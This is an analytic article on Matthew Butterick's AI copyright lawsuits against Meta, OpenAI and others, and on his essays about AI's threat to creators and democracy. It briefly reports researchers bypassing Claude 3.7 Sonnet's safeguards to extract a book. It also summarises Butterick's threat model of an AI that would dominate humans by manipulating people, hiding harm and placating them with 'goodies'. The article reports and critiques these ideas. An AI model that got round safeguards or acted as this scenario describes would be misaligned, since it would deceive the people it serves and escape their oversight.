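Some language models contain books in this sense. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested how readily models continue a passage word for word. One of Meta's later models, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who had earlier defended Meta in Kadrey's lawsuit, co-wrote the paper. In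 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* that they had recovered nearly all of a Harry Potter book from a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after bypassing its safeguards.

These results support the argument that models can hold copies, but they are a problem for a class action, which needs members with similar claims. J.K. Rowling would have a much stronger claim based on such copies than Kadrey would.

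### Meta wins on fair use

The surviving claim led to one of the first US rulings on whether training a generative model is fair use. On June 25, 2025, Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, who by then included Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz. He found Meta's use of the books "highly transformative", so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

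The plaintiffs argued that Llama could reproduce passages from their books, and that Meta had deprived them of fees for licensing the books as training data. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers", according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. The evidence showed that Llama would reproduce no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Meta had also trained its models further to stop them from memorizing and repeating certain text, according to the US Copyright Office's summary of the case. The argument about fees was circular because authors are entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair.

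Chhabria thought a third argument could often win. The argument is that a model trained on books can help people produce so many competing books that the originals sell less, even if none of the new ones copies anything. But the authors had barely raised it and offered no meaningful evidence, such as data on how AI-generated books had affected sales.

This gap is strange because Butterick had made the argument himself. In January 2023 he wrote on the artists' site that Stable Diffusion could "flood the market" and permanently damage artists' livelihoods, whether or not its images resembled theirs. Two and a half years later, Chhabria was asking for proof of almost the same harm. It is unclear who was responsible for the omission, because Boies Schiller had replaced the Saveri firm as lead counsel after Chhabria's criticism in September 2024.

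Evidence of lost sales might not have been enough for every judge. Two days before Chhabria's ruling, Judge William Alsup rejected the flooding argument in a similar case against Anthropic. He compared it to complaining that teaching children to write well would produce too many competing books.

Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* quotes Chhabria as writing that his decision "does not stand for the proposition" that Meta's training was lawful. He found that these authors had made the wrong arguments, and he expected that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. The ruling bound only the 13 plaintiffs because he had not certified a class.

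Two days later, Chhabria (2025) also rejected the authors' claim that Meta had removed copyright management information from their books. He reasoned that nobody can intend to aid an infringement when the use is fair. If other courts agree, leaving out an infringement claim, as the programmers did in the Copilot case, will not keep fair use out of the case.

### What remains of the cases

The Meta case is now about piracy. Meta downloaded books from shadow libraries with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually upload pieces of it to others at the same time. The plaintiffs say Meta therefore distributed their books as well as copying them. In March 2026 Chhabria let them add a claim that Meta had also helped other people infringe, but criticized their lawyers for not raising it in 2024. According to the Daily Journal, he was criticizing Boies Schiller.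 Saveri had received a separate rebuke.

The authors also asked to appeal part of the fair use ruling early. They challenged Chhabria's treatment of the downloads but not his finding that they had failed to prove market harm, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). The same blog's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026) reported that Chhabria called the issue "a difficult one" but refused in July because he expected a final judgment in one of the Meta cases soon and wanted the appeals court to consider everything together.

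Judge Chhabria will hear the next major motions on February 25, 2027. A trial against Meta is set for May 3, but the plaintiff is the magazine publisher Entrepreneur Media, not Kadrey and the other authors, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). PayAuthors also reported that Chhabria took over three newer suits by authors against Meta in October 2026.

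The OpenAI suits have moved to New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling them with cases brought by other authors and by news publishers. In March 2026, he gave the parties until November 6 to finish their written arguments on summary judgment but did not set a hearing, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

The NVIDIA and Databricks cases rest on the plainer claim that the companies copied books without permission. Judge Tigar, who also has the Copilot case, let most of the NVIDIA suit go ahead, including claims about models the authors could not yet identify, Bloomberg Law reported. The authors kept the Databricks suit going with evidence from discovery, according to Bloomberg Law. Judge Charles Breyer will hear summary judgment arguments in that case on December 18, 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary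 judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

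## Butterick's essays on AI, creators and democracy

Butterick's public argument has changed since he began suing AI companies. In 2023 he objected to how they obtained their training data but said he did not object to the technology itself. By June 2026 he was arguing that AI would damage American democracy even if it worked as its makers intended.

### The case for creators

Critics have called Butterick a Luddite, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In *Will AI obliterate the rule of law?* (2023), Butterick calls the label "bonkers" when applied to artists, most of whom work with software all day. He keeps up with four programming languages to run his font business, and wrote his own font editor. He says he would welcome AI tools that were legal and ethical. He does not mind competition, and notes that every wave of new technology displaces some jobs, but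 he objects that many generative AI products rest on "massive violations of law".

His other statements support this. He told Bloomberg Law that he had used AI techniques to program his own page layouts. In *Roberts on AI and the judiciary*, an essay on the Chief Justice's 2023 report about AI, he suggests that courts could use AI to flag briefs with doubtful citations or to estimate how many jurors to summon, as long as people still check the work. But because he objects to lawbreaking, his objection depends on what the law is. Judge Chhabria has since ruled for Meta on fair use, and if higher courts take the same view of AI training, much of Butterick's 2023 complaint will no longer hold.

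AI companies often say their models learn from books as people do. Butterick replied to Bloomberg Law that human learners do not need to copy millions of books. He added that the companies change their story, saying a model learns like a human until it does something nasty, then calling it "a black box". His point about copying is true but does little to show infringement, since Google also copied millions of books and won its copyright case.

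*AI scraping & "publicly available web data"* makes a better argument, one that hardly depends on whether a model learns. Butterick relies on people visiting his websites. A model could absorb his advice and repeat it in new words that nobody would call plagiarism, and he would still lose those readers. But copyright does not protect facts or ideas, and a person who studied his typography guide and wrote a rival one in their own words would normally be within the law. Unlike that person, a machine can do this to every author at once, which is close to the market-harm argument that Chhabria thought could win with evidence.

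In the same essay he refers believers in machine learning to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese messages so well that people outside the room assume the person understands them. Searle was arguing against the idea that following rules amounts to understanding. The argument is less useful in a copyright dispute, because liability for copying a book does not depend on whether the copier understood it.

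Some AI companies tell objecting authors to use robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to stay away from a website. Butterick points out that obeying the file is voluntary and that authors must keep adding new scrapers to it. The file also does nothing about sites such as Anna's Archive, which links to several pirated copies of his book.

Butterick wants a stable relationship between creators, AI companies and their customers. He told Bloomberg Law that if the companies don't pay, artists will lose their work, models will have less to train on, and customers will get a worse product. Models have kept improving since then, though his prediction is about what happens after artists give up.

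Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, told Bloomberg Law that creators should not be so quick to demonize a new technology. She noted that streaming opened up the music industry and that some artists already use AI. But streaming services license their music, which is roughly the arrangement Butterick is asking for. Mark Lemley, who was then representing Meta and Stability AI, expected the companies to win on the question of whether the law bans training without permission, and Meta later did.

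Advocates of copyright reform doubt that copyright is the right tool. Pluralistic's *How To Think About Scraping* calls it "a clumsy tool at best" in fights over labor and privacy, and defends web scraping because it makes research possible, such as studies of everyday language. Butterick grants that the reformers' criticisms have merit, but he would rather use existing laws and asks where the reformers will find the votes to change them. For 50 years, Congress has only strengthened and extended authors' rights, mostly to please large corporate owners.

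Some of Butterick's natural allies disliked his approach. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy told Bloomberg Law that talks about making the group a plaintiff in the Copilot suit failed because the lawyers cared more about money for programmers than about changing the system. Butterick declined to address this. Kuhn's complaint has some merit, since damages can compensate authors without keeping software free for everyone.

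### Handing decisions to machines

The rest of the 2023 essay starts from *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016), in which the law professor James Grimmelmann observed that copyright law largely "ignores robots". Under the fair use rulings he criticized, a researcher could have a computer skim a million books for free, while someone reading a few of them closely had to pay full price. This gave people a reason to have machines read for them.

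Butterick extends this to every decision a company can delegate. If the law punishes an act only when a person does it, businesses will have machines do it instead, which he calls "human-behavior laundering". His example is a health insurer that uses AI to kill off its least profitable customers, forcing its competitors to do the same. An AI system that refuses a loan leaves no memo explaining why, as a loan officer might. People also tend to trust a machine's answer too readily, a habit known as automation bias.

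Butterick extends the argument further than Grimmelmann's example supports. Grimmelmann was writing about a peculiarity of fair use, and other laws have no general exemption for machines. A lender that uses software to discriminate is still discriminating. The problem Butterick identifies is mainly one of proof, since the applicant may never learn why the software rejected them and a regulator may be unable to find out.

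His remedies fit that narrower problem quite well:

- Companies should disclose their training data, much as food makers print nutrition labels.
- People should be able to ask for a human to review their job application, loan request or medical record. He compares this to asking for a manual patdown at the airport.
- Companies that break the law should have to destroy the offending models and data, a penalty the Federal Trade Commission has already used.
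- Private lawsuits should fill some of the gap left by regulators. He doubted that Congress would act without a major catastrophe, partly because pension funds depend on technology stocks.

Human review may be the weakest of these. In his essay on courts, Butterick expects automation bias and cost-cutting to erode human checks over time, so a reviewer could end up approving whatever the computer recommends. Private lawsuits are limited too. Butterick's font business runs on the honor system because suing most infringers would cost more than it recovered. A class action partly solves this by combining many small claims, but only where the victims know what happened to them.

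### "Domination" and the odds of catastrophe

In *Domination*, Butterick discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The essay is undated, but Butterick's list of essays places it after the piece on the Chief Justice's report of December 31, 2023, and the list was online by January 2026, so he wrote it between those dates.

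Butterick defines AGI as "any synthetic intelligence that can dominate humans", whether or not it is clever. He compares the usual definition to asking a gorilla ten million years ago to describe a future human in terms of gorilla traits. He takes the gorilla example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who noted that gorillas' ancestors gave rise to ours and that gorillas now survive only as far as we allow.

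Butterick predicts that such an AGI would have five traits:

1. It would emerge without anyone having engineered it, and would be everywhere before people noticed. Laboratories and startups trying to build AGI would fail, or would redefine the term and declare success.
2. It would arise by the simplest available means. It would need people to maintain things like the power grid, and would manipulate them as internet advertising does.
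3. It would cause no visible harm for a long time, since harm provokes resistance. It might even give people "goodies" to keep them content.
4. It would probably be "brutally stupid", which would lead people to underestimate it.
5. It would harm people without meaning to, as a tornado destroys a house.

The likeliest result, in his view, is an "ad network gone rogue".

Laboratories' work has since made the first and fourth traits look doubtful. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson described an OpenAI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. Engineers built that system on purpose, and it is not stupid. No laboratory has built AGI in Butterick's sense, because no AI dominates humanity, but his definition would exclude a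 machine that outperformed people at everything while still obeying them. He also cites the Chinese Room against the idea that language models can be truly intelligent, which is odd because his essay argues that a machine could dominate humanity without being truly intelligent. The other three traits do not depend on who builds the system. A very capable AI from a laboratory could also work through people, show no symptoms for years and do harm without intending it.

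The essay also contains an argument from expected value, in which one multiplies how good or bad each outcome is by its probability and adds up the results. Butterick claims that "no matter how small the probability of AI catastrophe", the outcome is bad enough to outweigh any likely benefits. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of saving 10 million lives, and some much smaller chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected benefit is:

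0.9 × 10 million = 9 million lives saved

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Which is larger? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | The expected deaths, by far |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | The expected benefit, narrowly |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | The expected benefit, by far |

The expected harms and benefits are equal when the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 890. Also counting 8 trillion future people who would never be born lowers that threshold to about 1 in 890,000, but below it the benefits are still greater. Butterick's "no matter how small" holds only if the catastrophe is infinitely bad. In that case the same argument also counts against giving up AI, which might be the one tool that could stop some other extinction. He acknowledges that AI's supporters make "a symmetric argument" about its benefits. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe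 is, and he gives no estimate.

### AI that works as intended

In *Extinction-level capitalism*, published in June 2026, Butterick now compares literal human extinction to a lightning strike and worries about a slower threat to liberal democracy, meaning majority rule combined with individual rights and limits on government. He thinks liberal democracy depends on ordinary people having economic value, because citizens who lose their economic relevance also lose their political relevance. AI could take that value away even if it works as intended.

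Butterick takes his framework from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that machines can rearrange power without anyone intending it. One of Winner's examples is a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, Davis, that worked very well but was too expensive for small farms. Its success reduced the number of tomato growers in California from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973 and eliminated some 32,000 jobs.

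Butterick concludes that AI is "inherently political". Winner, however, used the harvester to show how much a technology's effects depend on how people design and introduce it. He reserved the phrase for technologies such as the atomic bomb, which he thought required a strict chain of command. If AI is more like the harvester, people have more room to change its effects than Butterick's phrase implies. AI differs from the harvester in price, however. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A small firm can rent AI that it could never afford to build, so any concentration of power is more likely among the companies that supply it.

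In 2023 Butterick set job losses aside as a normal effect of new technology, but in 2026 he makes them central. He calls this wave "unprecedented" because AI can do so many kinds of work, threatens highly educated workers most, and arrives after 50 years of weak wage growth. He notes that AI executives have promised to replace labor and that investors reward it. One company's stock rose nearly 25% after its chief executive cut 40% of the staff and credited AI. Employers therefore have a reason to dismiss people before AI can do their jobs.

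According to the figures he cites, American productivity has grown 74.4% since 1973 and wages only 9.2%. He writes that wages would be "more than double" had they kept pace. His own numbers give a smaller gap:

1.744 ÷ 1.092 ≈ 1.60

Wages would be about 60% higher. That is still a large loss, and it supports his point that AI would add to an old trend.

He also warns employers that AI is "a poisoned chalice". A company that replaces its experts with rented AI saves money at first, but its competitors can rent the same AI, and the price of what they all sell collapses. The AI supplier can then enter the market too. He expects this to happen to startups that sell AI to law firms, and perhaps to the law firms.

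### "Middling results"

Butterick writes in the same essay that AI has been "gruesomely expensive and delivered middling results". He is right about the expense. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web (November 2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. His judgment about results was out of date within months. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 25% for writing code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs, but the system can also prove the Unique Games Conjecture.

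Some of Butterick's side arguments depend on that judgment. He suggests that companies may buy AI mainly to show that they can afford it, and cites the critic Ed Zitron's view that AI only has to match an executive's fantasy of what work looks like. Both arguments are less convincing when the software does the work. His main argument assumes the opposite, that AI succeeds, and it becomes stronger as AI improves.

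### Welfare from a private company

AI executives have promised that everyone will be rich in a world without much work. Butterick doubts this, since energy and raw materials would still cost money, but accepts it for the sake of argument and asks who would hand out the "goodies". Governments could tax AI companies and spend the money, or prices could fall until most things were nearly free. He thinks the companies would most likely provide food, health care and other needs directly, like the company towns of the late 19th century.

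That would change people's rights. The First Amendment protects an American who insults the government from losing their unemployment check, but a private company could cut off a customer who insulted it. People who relied on AI companies would also tend to side with them against the government. Earlier workers could strike as well as vote, but these citizens could not strike because they would have lost their jobs to the companies supporting them.

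The argument is weakest in moving from unemployment to dependence. Butterick calls high taxes on AI companies "inconceivable" because the companies would never consent, but governments do not need a taxpayer's consent. Millions of newly unemployed people would still have their votes and public benefits when the choice had to be made. He does have reason to think the government would be short of money. It got 48% of its revenue from income taxes and 36% from payroll taxes in 2023, so 30% unemployment could cost it about a quarter of its revenue if both fell in proportion. But income tax also applies to investment income, which would presumably rise if AI companies did as well as he assumes.

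AI suppliers may not do so well. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covered a congressional report that American companies are adopting cheap Chinese models they can download and adapt. If such models stay close behind the best ones, AI could hurt its suppliers too, leaving them little profit to help with anyone's living costs.

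### Venezuela and Norway

No country yet has an economy built around AI, so Butterick looks at countries that depend on oil. Economists describe a resource curse, in which oil draws workers and investment away from other industries while a small elite fights to control the income. A government that depends on oil revenue also has less need to tax its citizens, and therefore to answer to them.

Venezuela was a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s. Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, put loyalists in charge of the national oil company and spent its revenue on popular social programs. He used that popularity to end term limits and take control of the courts. After oil prices fell in 2014, his successor, Nicolás Maduro, established a dictatorship.

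Norway fits Butterick's argument less well. It found oil in the 1960s, set up a state company to produce it and later put the surplus into a public fund now worth more than $2 trillion. He argues that oil wealth has harmed even Norway through looser public spending, school dropouts and unemployment. But his warning is about democracy, and he himself calls Norway "a robust liberal democracy".

Another problem with the comparison is that the governments of oil states receive the oil money themselves, which frees them from depending on their citizens. In Butterick's future, private companies receive the AI money and the government grows poorer. The comparison better fits a proposal he mentions in passing, that the US government buy shares in AI companies. A president who controlled a large income from AI would be in something like Chávez's position, and Butterick warns AI executives to think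 carefully before offering a president a stake.

The blog Kottke.org recommended the essay on June 15, 2026. The post, *On Inherent AI Risk*, consists mostly of long excerpts and ends, "I could have easily excerpted the whole thing."

Butterick's 2023 remedies would do little about any of this. A company could disclose its training data, offer human review and obey every copyright ruling, and still replace its customers' employees with AI. The 2026 essay has no comparable list of policies. Butterick asks readers to vote for people who take their rights seriously, and says he supports organized labor. He thinks citizens have the upper hand, at least for now, because AI companies "need us more than we need them".
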